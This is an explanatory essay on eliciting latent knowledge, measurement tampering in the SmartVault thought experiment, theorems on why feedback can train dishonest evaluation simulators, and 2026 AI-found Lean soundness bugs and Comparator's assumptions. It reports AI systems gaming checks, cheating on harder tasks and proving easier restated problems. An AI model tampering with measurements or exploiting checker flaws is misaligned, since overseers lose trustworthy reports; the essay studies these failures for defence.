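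The post still gives two reasons to fear this approach. First, a "sensor reading" may be, to the model, whatever ends up in a file in some data center. An AI that gained control of the data center could rewrite the file, however good the sensors were. Second, the most capable systems would in effect be trying to tamper all the time, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them. The post admits that this second fear is a vague unease that careful thought about the actual risks might remove.

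So the disagreement is mostly about whether defenders can stay ahead, which no thought experiment about a vault is going to settle.

### What if the predictor doesn't know either?

Asking the predictor about the diamond works only if the predictor knows the answer. If a perfect fake produces the same readings as the real diamond, the predictor can forecast the readings without working out which one is on the pedestal, as Wentworth points out. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Wentworth and others, further argues that for some reasonable predictor designs, even a direct translator would answer "yes" regardless of where the diamond was, although the plan contains enough information to work out the truth.

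The Alignment Research Center post on mechanisms gives an analogy from arithmetic. You can test whether a number *n* is prime by raising a smaller number *a* to the power *n* and dividing the result by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. Most other numbers fail the test quickly, but a few pass for every choice of *a*. The smallest of these, 561 (3 × 11 × 17), passes because, by coincidence, subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560.

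Suppose a model represents "prime" only as "passes this test". Even if it were honest, it couldn't report that 561 is composite, because it has no separate information about whether 561 is prime. Similarly, a predictor might predict that the screen will show a diamond without having anything inside it that distinguishes a safe diamond from a tampered camera.

Christiano calls this an extremely weird situation, and better tests for primes exist. But if it can happen, it is a problem for every method that relies on the model's knowledge. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes that the two cases at least leave different traces in the computation, which is the idea behind its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

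### The worst-case standard

Many of the objections so far begin "but suppose that..." because Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game between a *builder*, who proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a *breaker*, who describes a situation in which that method would fail. The builder can object that the situation is impossible or inconsistent, but not that it is unlikely. The breaker must use clear cases, where the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

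For example, the builder suggests that a person should operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the data with what they really did. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get some of these answers wrong. The breaker replies that a reporter could instead imitate a viewer who checks for every software weakness a person could think of. This reporter would answer correctly in training but fail when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no person knows.

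The builder next tries using AI assistants to teach people whatever they are missing. The breaker answers that this might take far more computing than the vault's AI did. For example, training a network that can also explain why a protein folds as it does may take much more computing than training one that only predicts how it folds.

The builder could also penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while a direct translator only has to look things up. But the breaker can make the predictor as large and strange as they like. The translator then gets more complicated while the human simulator stays the same size, so the penalty eventually favors the human simulator.

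Christiano and colleagues accept such harsh rules because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterward, with little warning and no time to invent another. They also like the speed, since they can reject an idea on paper much faster than they could run an experiment.

*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* objects that the standard is too demanding. It discusses debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and amplification (IDA), in which people and AI systems break a hard question into parts small enough for a person to check. The post expresses surprise that the objection to both methods is only that they might need too much computing, not that they have a fatal flaw, and it argues that this is a strange reason to reject a vault. In its example, an owner buys the cheap SmartVault instead of a debate-based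 one at five times the price, then returns from vacation to find the door open and a photograph in front of the camera.

I think the objection is right about the vault, because an owner who wants to keep a diamond can pay for a more expensive guard. But as the post says, cost matters much more if AI companies are racing each other, because a safe method that costs several times as much may never get used. That is a claim about companies and prices, and the report gives no figures for it, only saying that a large difference in cost is plausible.

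A method that fails in some imaginable world may still work in ours, so a counterexample doesn't show that the method is useless in practice. Christiano and colleagues say that a practical attempt would use many of the ideas they reject. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since changed direction. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), the center's more concrete goal is now to understand a network's outputs better than one could by running it on random examples. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher explains why they became skeptical of the program.

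### The 2022 prize

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that survived all known counterexamples. An entry could win without solving the problem, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered, and they fell into a few families, each with its own counterexample. These are some of the main ones:

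| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward reporters whose answers vary with what is really happening | The reporter varies its answers at random, among stories that fit the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI | The reporter uses its answers as a code, for example on questions where people can't tell what is true |
| Penalize answers that jump when the world changes only slightly | The predictor's own description of the world may jump, as a sentence does when someone inserts "not" |
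| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It may take less information to tell what a person will believe than to tell what is true |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may switch to a new way of modeling the world, where starting to simulate a person is the simpler change |

All five try to favor the direct translator using a criterion other than whether its answers match the labels. ARC had encouraged this because it suspected that better training data alone would not be enough.

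Some entrants proposed adding sensors, placing them at random or making them harder to tamper with. ARC referred them to its earlier counterexamples and explained that it was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. The contest therefore didn't test how well a real vault with good hidden sensors would do.

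## What exactly separates the two cases?

The difference between the two cases can't be only that a proof is mathematical and a diamond is physical. Rain is also physical and a rain gauge is a sensor, yet anyone can check a forecast of rain by looking in the gauge the next morning.

Checking an output is enough to establish a claim, whoever or whatever produced it, when four conditions hold:

1. The output, together with fixed definitions, settles whether the claim is true.
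2. The checker is sound, so it never accepts a false claim.
3. The system can affect the verdict only through the output it hands over.
4. The claim that the checker tests is the claim that people care about.

Buzzard's four questions about Lean proofs cover soundness, interference and the wording of the claim. None of them is about whether the output settles the claim, because a formal proof always does.

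### The proof and the vault

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis can meet all four conditions. Nothing in the outside world can change whether a proof term has the right type. Several independent checkers accepted the term, and the statement was taken from Mathlib.

The condition about interference matters because a Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and Comparator's sandbox isn't a complete defense. Comparator's instructions on Reservoir list several assumptions behind its guarantee. For example, the person checking must control or trust everything that their own statement of the theorem imports, and must not have tried to compile the submitted proof beforehand. If they had, a hostile file could already have changed something that the check relies on.

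The SmartVault fails two of the conditions. The owner can't tell from the footage whether the diamond is there, because a real diamond, a good fake and a photograph can all produce the same picture. The system can also affect the owner's verdict by moving an arm in front of the camera.

These two failures can occur separately. Even if the system couldn't reach the camera, a thief's perfect counterfeit would still look right. A Lean file that made the computer print "accepted" would corrupt the verdict, even though the proof inside it was plainly valid or invalid.

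Weakening the claim to "this video shows a diamond" would make it checkable, but it wouldn't answer the owner's question about the diamond itself. The video is enough to determine whether the weaker claim is true, and a person can check that almost perfectly.

### Which kinds of influence matter?

For physical outcomes, the condition about interference must be stated more carefully. The vault is supposed to influence the camera picture by keeping the diamond on its pedestal, but it can also change the picture in other ways.

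In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues analyze such situations with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark a system's decisions and its score, called the utility. In one example, a system picks posts to show a user and is scored by the number of clicks. The posts affect the clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions.

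Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control something exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the system's decision through that thing to the score. The system that picks posts could therefore gain by making its users' opinions more extreme, but it would gain nothing this way if opinions had no effect on the score.

In the vault's diagram, one chain runs from the actions to the diamond, then to the picture and the owner's rating. Another runs from the actions straight to the picture. A measurement of a physical outcome is independent when every chain from the system's decision to the reading goes through the outcome.

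The bypass can also happen after the camera has recorded the scene correctly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the inputs to a score from tampering with the function that computes it. Holding up a photograph would tamper with the inputs, while rewriting the program that turns the owner's ratings into a score would tamper with the function, and a better camera wouldn't prevent that.

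### Three classes of outcome

Outcomes then fall into three classes.

| Class | Example | What can let a bad result pass |
|---|---|---|
| Closed formal domain | A Lean proof | A faulty checker or the wrong statement |
| Outcome known by independent measurement | Tomorrow's rainfall, read from a gauge | Chance errors, a faulty instrument or a poor choice of what to measure |
| Outcome whose measurement the system can influence | The diamond in the SmartVault | Any fault of an independent measurement, and also measurement tampering |

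Only closed formal domains can meet all four conditions. An independent measurement doesn't settle a claim with certainty, but a system's rain forecast can't change the reading on a rain gauge, so relying on sensors isn't a fault in itself. People can judge the forecasts as accurately as their gauges measure rain, without examining how the system made them.

Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Friedl and colleagues imagine that their weather system learns that the wind gauge at its station has jammed and always shows "no wind". If the developers score its answers against a different station with a working gauge, a capable system will ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from its other data. If they score its answers against the jammed gauge, "no wind" will be marked correct even in a gale. The system can't influence either station, but only scoring against the working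 gauge rewards correct answers.

An outcome's class depends on the system's access to the instruments as well as on the subject. The weather forecaster would move into the vault's class if it maintained the software that collects the gauge readings. The class can also change as a system becomes more capable and finds ways to reach an instrument it previously couldn't. This is one reason Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on independent sensors. They recommend having many, but think any success would at best depend on circumstances.

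### Why correct feedback may not produce honest answers

Developers might try to avoid the measurement problem by training a system to answer questions honestly. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorems concern this plan, and they also use causal influence diagrams.

In such a diagram, a variable is *observable* for a decision if it has an arrow into that decision, and *latent* otherwise. This includes the evaluator's decision about whether an answer is right. In the weather example, sunshine has arrows to the measurements but none to the score, because the developers never observed it.

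Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the system's model of the world. For example, a football referee might rely on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If the referee passes on one of their mistakes, the answer is honest but not truthful. A system is *robustly capable* if it gets the best possible score however its circumstances change, for example when the weather reports start coming from a hotter country.

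By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes during training, every robustly capable system is dishonest. A mistake is learnable when the best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from the best guess about the truth. Suppose the vault's owner always believes a perfect photograph. A system that answers "the diamond is gone" then loses points every time, so the best-scoring system answers "the diamond is there" even though its own model shows that it isn't. Friedl and colleagues call such a system an *evaluation simulator*, which is a human simulator whose evaluator may be a program.

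Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the owner presses the wrong button one time in fifty, at random, the AI still does best on average by giving the true answer.

The proof builds on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which shows that a system that copes with every such shift must have learned how causes and effects are connected in its environment. Theorem 5.1 assumes, as that paper does, that the system makes one kind of decision and has one score, that different circumstances call for different answers, and that the answer doesn't affect anything else that feeds into the score. Even then, the result covers "almost all" environments rather than every one.

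Because answers are required to have no side effects, the system in Theorem 5.1 can't tamper with the camera or influence the evaluator. It still learns to give false answers, because something else has fooled the evaluator. So keeping the measurements out of a system's reach isn't enough to make its answers honest.

Even if developers train only on cases that the evaluator judges correctly, they may get an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Theorem 5.2 shows that this can happen when the evaluator would err in some situation outside training and the training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training cases. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an engineer who correctly labels every piece of code in the training set as correct or incorrect, but who would miss subtler flaws in other code.

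The proof compares two goals, "give the true answer" and "give the answer the evaluator will approve". As with the vault's two reporters, training feedback can't distinguish them, because they lead to different answers only where the evaluator is wrong. This argument doesn't need the assumptions from Richens and Everitt, so it applies more widely than Theorem 5.1.

The theorem's conclusion is also weaker, because it shows only that training *may* go wrong. It assumes that training is indifferent among all the systems that would score perfectly, but real training methods don't choose among them at random. If they reliably favored honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply. It also wouldn't apply to a method that could tell the two systems apart by reading their internals.

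Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that every question has a clear meaning for both. They expect that dropping this assumption would raise further problems.

### Why a perfect checker escapes both theorems

Both theorems apply only to an evaluator that is wrong on at least one possible input. Friedl and colleagues point out that an infallible evaluator can't make learnable mistakes, so Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply to one. They don't discuss proof checkers, but an infallible checker also falls outside the premise of Theorem 5.2, because "give the true answer" and "give the answer the checker will approve" reward the same answers on every possible input.

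Whether Lean's kernel is an infallible checker depends on the question. Soundness means that it never accepts an invalid proof, but an infallible checker must also never reject a valid one. The kernel is designed to meet both requirements when the question is "Is this file a valid proof of this statement?", unless it runs out of time or memory. But it can't settle "Is this conjecture true?" until somebody supplies a proof. A person who asks an AI system for its opinion about an unproved conjecture therefore has no infallible checker to compare the answer with, and the theorems become relevant again.

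The checker also has to stay as it is. Friedl and colleagues count any change in how a variable behaves as a possible shift in circumstances, and the evaluator is one of the variables. A hacked computer that prints "accepted" for every file would be such a shift. The exemption therefore holds only while nobody, including the AI system, can alter the checker. (Real checkers also have rare bugs, which a capable system might find.)

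### How many accepted results are fakes?

The theorems don't show how *often* an evaluator will accept something false, but a short calculation gives a feel for it. Suppose a system produces candidates one after another until the evaluator accepts one. Each candidate has a probability *g* of being truly good, in which case the evaluator accepts it, and a probability *f* of being a convincing fake. The evaluator rejects everything else. Fakes then make up this share of what it accepts:

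*f* / (*f* + *g*)

In the table, *f* stays at 1 in 10,000 while the task gets harder, so good candidates become rarer. The last two columns give the average number of candidates until the first acceptance.

| Chance that a candidate is good (*g*) | Share of fakes among accepted results | Candidates needed | Candidates needed with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | about 900 | 1,000 |
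| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | about 9,900 | 1,000,000 |

On the hardest task, the evaluator that can be fooled accepts an output about a hundred times sooner than a sound checker would, and that output is almost always a fake. This would look like rapid progress to someone who sees only the acceptances. With a sound checker, *f* is zero, so the share of fakes is zero however hard the task is, but the search may take very long or never finish.

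*Odds Law* (2026) states the same effect in terms of odds. Acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by a fixed factor, the chance of accepting a good candidate divided by the chance of accepting a bad one. A check that passes every good candidate and one in 10,000 bad ones has a factor of 10,000. It turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 1,000,000 into only 1 to 100.

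Searching longer doesn't make the accepted result any less likely to be a fake. When *g* is 1 in 1,000, the chance that the evaluator has accepted something is about 67% after 1,000 candidates and nearly 100% after 10,000, but the chance that the accepted result is a fake is 9% in both cases. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves more generally that the chance of success is the chance that the evaluator accepts anything times the fraction of accepted candidates that are good, and more candidates raise only the first of these.

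Measurements on mathematics problems fit the prediction that harder tasks have more fakes. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic check accepted an answer, then had human experts recheck the accepted answers. The experts judged 28% of them false for problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges marked only 24% and 13% false in the hardest group, so an overseer who relied on them would have badly underestimated how many accepted answers were false.

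The share stays constant only for a single task. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that it rises with the number of attempts over a set of programming problems. Models solve the easy problems early, which leaves the hard ones, where false solutions are more common. When they counted the harm of a false solution as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing cost nothing. Those models are now old, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their age.

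The calculation also assumes that the search stops at the first candidate the evaluator accepts. The SmartVault instead picks the plan with the highest score, and in the robbery example the photograph scored 99% while the trapdoor scored 95%. If the best fakes score slightly higher than the best honest plans, a long enough search will almost always end with a fake, however rare fakes are. Iyengar found that as this kind of search gets longer, only the share of good candidates among those with the very highest scores matters.

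*f* can also change as tasks get harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often at games such as Wordle when the games were harder. None of the 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cheated less on harder versions of its tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.2%.

A more capable system may raise both *f* and *g*. Iyengar found that wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests when a stronger model had written them. But stronger models also write more correct programs, and in Stroebl and colleagues' experiments this effect was larger, so fakes made up a smaller share of what passed. Whether a more capable system raises or lowers the share of fakes therefore depends on whether *f* or *g* grows faster.

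Independent measurements have a great advantage when their errors are random, because repeating them makes a false pass less likely. If a test passes a bad candidate by luck one time in 100, the candidate will pass two such tests one time in 10,000 and three one time in a million. An overseer facing a harder task can lower *f* by running more tests.

Repetition helps much less when the same thing causes the error each time. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges can even make matters worse, if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. This happened on those mathematics problems, though not on a set of science questions. In the vault example, the owner could watch the same faked footage ten times without learning where the diamond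 is.

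## Can a capable system get a false result past a formal checker?

Yes. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found at least five ways to make Lean accept a proof of a false statement, and Lean's developers have fixed all five. A system can also get a false result through without a kernel bug if the checker only approximates the property people care about, or if the theorem it proves isn't the one they meant.

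### Conditions tested at sample points

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes came from evaluators that relied on a cheap, unreliable language model for part of the verdict. Others came from evaluators that checked conditions such as positivity, which requires that a function never go below zero, at only some of the function's infinitely many points.

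Suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a system submits *x*² − *x* + 0.2. The four values are 0.2, 0.2, 2.2 and 6.2, so the function passes. But at 0.5 its value is −0.05.

Testing at every tenth would catch this function, but it would miss (*x* − 0.52)(*x* − 0.58), which is positive at 0.5 and 0.6 and negative between 0.52 and 0.58. Any finite set of test points leaves gaps where a function can dip below zero, and if such dips improve the score, a strong search will tend to find them.

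A proof can cover all the points at once. For example, *x*² − *x* + 0.3 equals (*x* − 0.5)² + 0.05, and a square is never negative, so this function never falls below 0.05.

An evaluator can also keep the same sample points but apply a stricter test at each one. Between 0 and 1, the slope of *x*² − *x* + 0.3 is never steeper than 1, and no point is more than 0.05 from the nearest tenth, so the function can't fall more than 0.05 below its value at the nearest tenth. Since its value is at least 0.05 at every tenth, it can't be negative in between. The function with the hidden dip fails this test because its value at 0.5 is only 0.0016.

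The arithmetic has to be exact as well. Computers usually store decimals with small rounding errors, so 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.3 comes out slightly above zero and would pass a test for being positive. Calculating with fractions avoids this. If the candidate is a chain of straight segments whose corners have fractions as coordinates, the evaluator only has to check the corners, because a straight segment never goes below its lower end.

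Exact checks can also keep false results out of a search through much larger programs. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, had AI agents rewrite SAT solvers, which decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. A solver that gave up early and answered "no" would look very fast, so it's important to check the proofs behind such answers. Over 70 rounds, the system discarded four versions that failed the checks on their behavior or their proofs. The best solver solved 347 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, while that year's winner solved 334.

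### Bugs in proof checkers

Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero used two AI provers to verify cryptographic code. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (May 2026), they wrote that AI output "cannot compromise soundness", because Lean's kernel checks every proof. That claim depends on the kernel having no soundness bugs. Mario Carneiro had already found one in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, as Niels Voss recalls in Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. That bug had been fixed, but in July 2026 people working with AI models started finding more.

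People usually discover such a bug when they get the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's standard example of a statement that has no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so anyone who can prove `False` can prove any other statement.

On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof file contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

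De Moura's postmortem, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that getting a false result past both checkers took two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain type definitions. Nanoda made that check, but a different bug led it to accept the expression that Lean never inspected. Nanoda's bug already had a fix by the time anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggests that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs.

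Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. Lean (2026) warned in the notes to version 4.32.2 that the bug worked even through Comparator.

Three days before Kumar's file appeared, Lean (2026) released version 4.32.1 to fix a bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove `False`, which the company's internal models had found. The table combines these release notes with the September notes for version 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026).

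| Flaw in Lean | Found by | What happened with other checks |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel allowed stray variables in one kind of definition | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator was not affected |
| The kernel skipped a check on some type definitions | Kumar, with AI assistance | A week-old nanoda also accepted the false proof, because of its own bug |
| The kernel's verdict on whether two expressions are equal could depend on what it had compared before | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda caught both exploits |
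| The kernel could fail to recognize a proposition | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda accepted the false proof too; lean4lean probably doesn't have the bug |
| A memory counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Checkers that don't use Lean's runtime were not affected |

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (Lean, 2026) list five soundness bugs, including the first two in the table. Two of these bugs affected people who used Comparator without an outside checker such as nanoda. The notes for version 4.33.1 (Lean, 2026) add that older versions of an outside arithmetic library could make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases, and that Lean's own Linux releases had been using one of those versions. They also show that the first fix for the bug about propositions was incomplete, because the developers later found the same faulty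 code copied into another file.

People have found bugs in proof assistants other than Lean. In 2026 they found seven in Rocq's kernel with Claude's help. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post about the Collatz file, says people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

In most of these cases someone was deliberately looking for bugs, and ordinary mathematical work would almost never trigger them. The cases show that models can find such bugs when asked, but not how often a model would use one when asked only for a proof.

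One older case comes closer to that. In Rute's thread, Voss also recounts that someone noticed false proofs in the published paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover. The proofs relied on a bug in an old version of Lean that let a failed search close a goal with a silent "sorry". The bug was not a deep flaw in the kernel, and listing the axioms the proofs used would have exposed the "sorry".

Sometimes a false theorem looks checked when it isn't. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with the blue check marks that Lean's users associate with success. This happened because the compiled version of a function for cutting up text behaved differently from the function's logical definition. Such a mismatch matters when a proof relies on compiled code for a step, but that reliance normally appears in the proof's list of axioms.

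### How much do extra checkers help?

Comparator, which Lean launched in June 2026, is meant for proofs from people or systems that might cheat. If a submission passes, the theorem has the requested statement, and the kernel accepts a proof of it that uses only the permitted axioms.

Lean's *Comparator* lists six assumptions behind this guarantee. Two came up earlier, that the imports are trusted and that the submission hasn't been compiled beforehand. The others are that the right tools are installed, that the submission can't escape the sandbox, that the kernel is correct, and that the user isn't running the check from a privileged account. The sandbox depends on the operating system and the hardware, and the recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox.

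With nanoda turned on, we no longer have to assume that the kernel is correct, only that either the kernel or nanoda is. That would be very safe if the two checkers failed only at random and independently.

But a system that is trying to cheat can look for a flaw in each of two checkers and then build one file that exploits both flaws, as the Collatz file did. Each additional checker still makes this harder, because the same file has to get past all of them. De Moura's postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, as long as people keep every checker up to date.

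The Lean Kernel Arena helps them do that. Lean runs the arena's 36 checkers on a shared set of tests and ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, considering speed only after correctness. The checkers include ones written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX, a typesetting language.

In the results from late November 2026, the official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs. Con-leche rejected 94 and gave no verdict on the other three. Nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six, so a checker chosen at random might not add much protection.

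The arena can only include tricks that somebody has thought of, so a checker with a perfect score resists those 97 proofs but may still be unsound. Con-leche's soundness proof also covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, at least those that target its checking procedure.

Some people now treat these bugs as security problems. An advisory published by Openwall (2026) requested an entry for one of them in the public register of software vulnerabilities and criticized the Lean project for having no private channel for reporting such flaws.

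### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still accept a correct proof of a useless theorem. For example, "if *n* is an even prime greater than 2, then *n* is a million" is true, because there are no such primes. If the assumptions of a long formal theorem contradict each other, a system can likewise prove any conclusion from them. Rute mentions placing inconsistent assumptions before a theorem as one of the simplest ways to make a proof look better than it is.

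Some problems leave part of the statement for the system to fill in, which can give the system another way to pass the checker without solving the problem. Suppose the task is to state whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and prove the answer. In Lean's example, the system fills in "the Riemann hypothesis" instead of "true" or "false", then proves that the Riemann hypothesis holds exactly when the Riemann hypothesis holds. The proof is valid but doesn't establish whether the hypothesis is true. Comparator's instructions therefore require another check of every such answer, possibly by a person.

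A model can also prove a different statement from the one it was given. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, describes models that rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. Comparator catches this if someone has already written the right statement in Lean, but not if the model's translation is the only formal statement.

Famous conjectures are therefore the easier case. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow points out that an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches a lemma in a preprint, even if the author cooperates.

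For software, the statement being proved often covers too little. *who watches the watchers* (2026) examines a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing found two bugs, neither of them in the proven code. One let an attacker make the program unusable, which no theorem had ruled out. The other was in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct.

### A bet on the next false proof

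Two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, have bet $256 on whether a false proof will get past human experts as well. Max wins if all of this happens within a year of the bet's publication:

- Someone posts an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time looking at it and discussing it on the Lean community's chat forum, for example because it claims an important result.
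- People take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a bug.

The loser gives the money to a charity that the winner chooses.

Max expects AI companies to train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, and thinks this training will teach them to cheat. Thomas agrees that models will cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs, but doubts that a false proof would survive close inspection. Lean's users can take the exported data, which can't run code, and examine it in many ways. For instance, if you write the faulty definition from the Collatz file back out as ordinary Lean source, Lean reports an error before it reaches the kernel. Thomas does worry about a small trick hidden in a very large proof, since models can easily write 100 million lines.

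The bet was still open in early December 2026, and nobody seems to have found a qualifying proof. The Collatz file came too early to count, and people who reviewed it saw the cheat. But the bet can only measure how long discovery takes, because Max would lose if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year.

### Isn't the verdict itself a measurement?

A skeptic could object that checking a proof differs less from checking a vault than it seems to. When Lean accepts a proof, that is a physical event inside a computer. The mathematician learns of it from a message on a screen, just as the vault's owner learns about the vault from a camera picture. A system that controlled the computer could display "accepted" for any file.

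This is right as a description of a single check. For example, whether the overflowing memory counter could be exploited depended on how much free memory the machine had. Comparator's guarantee also depends on the hardware, according to its instructions.

But a proof is a fixed text, so anyone with a copy can check it again on another computer, ten years later, or with a checker written after the system produced the proof. The result of the new check doesn't depend on what happened during the first one. Two checkers wrongly accepted the Collatz file in July, but their current versions reject it.

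A proof file, together with the definitions it uses, contains everything that determines whether the proof is valid, so people can recheck it later. The vault's owner may have no way to find out what happened last Tuesday night. A better camera would only show events from now on, and if the fake was perfect, studying the old recording again won't expose it.

This reply works only if someone can run a check that the system doesn't control. Checking again would be useless if an AI could tamper with every computer that might ever read the file, but that would take much more power than controlling one vault. A single untampered check would expose the fake. Someone has to run that check, but for most proofs it takes seconds or minutes.

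The new check also has to differ from the old one in the part that might be faulty. Rerunning the check on another computer will correct a random hardware fault, but if that computer runs the same buggy kernel, it will probably make the same mistake. Adding more computers can't establish whether people wrote down the theorem they wanted.

A later check also doesn't undo what people did because they trusted the false result. A mathematician who builds on a false theorem for a month loses that month's work. If a hospital installs software because a buggy kernel accepted its security proof, rechecking the proof with a corrected kernel will reveal the mistake, but the patients' records may already be gone.

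## Which claims in mathematics and computing can be settled by checking?

Checking can settle some claims about a computer program but not others. Suppose a bakery has 4 hours of oven time and 6 kilograms of flour. A batch of bread takes 1 hour and 3 kilograms, a batch of cakes takes 2 hours and 1 kilogram, and every batch earns the same profit. A planning program gives 1.6 batches of bread and 1.2 of cakes, 2.8 in all, as the best plan.

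The baker can confirm this without trusting the program. The plan is possible because it uses exactly the 4 hours of oven time and 6 kilograms of flour available. To check that no plan does better, the baker can count each hour of oven time as 0.4 points and each kilogram of flour as 0.2 points. A batch of either kind then uses exactly 1 point, and the bakery has 2.8 points in total, so no plan can make more than 2.8 batches. The two point values are a certificate, just as the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 were.

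The baker might also want to know whether the program finds the best plan for *every* bakery, and establishing that takes a proof. The baker has to time the program to find out whether it will answer before the shop opens, because that depends on the computer.

### Counting steps and timing them

The bakery's problem is a tiny case of *linear programming*, which airlines and factories use to plan with thousands of limits. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for it that is *strongly polynomial*, meaning it is efficient and its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimization.

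OpenAI's model also solved the other one by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean has verified the disproof. The proof about the linear programming algorithm has not been formalized yet, so its readers depend on experts who have worked through it. Anyone can still check the algorithm's answer to a particular problem the way the baker did.

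The Fourier transform splits a signal, such as a sound, into its frequencies. For decades the best known method took about *n* log *n* operations for *n* measurements. OpenAI announced a very slightly faster method in October 2026, and in November it proved that the number of operations needed is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that the November result has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

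The proof also shows that no linear circuit can use fewer operations, which no amount of testing could establish. In a linear circuit, the standard model for this problem, each step only adds numbers or multiplies them by constants.

For about a million measurements, log *n* is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the formulas give 21 million operations for the old method and 4.7 million for the new one. But the formulas leave out constant multipliers. If the multiplier were 100 for the new method and 1 for the old one, the new method would need fewer operations only when log *n* was above 10,000. No signal will ever be that long, because it would need more measurements than there are atoms in the universe.

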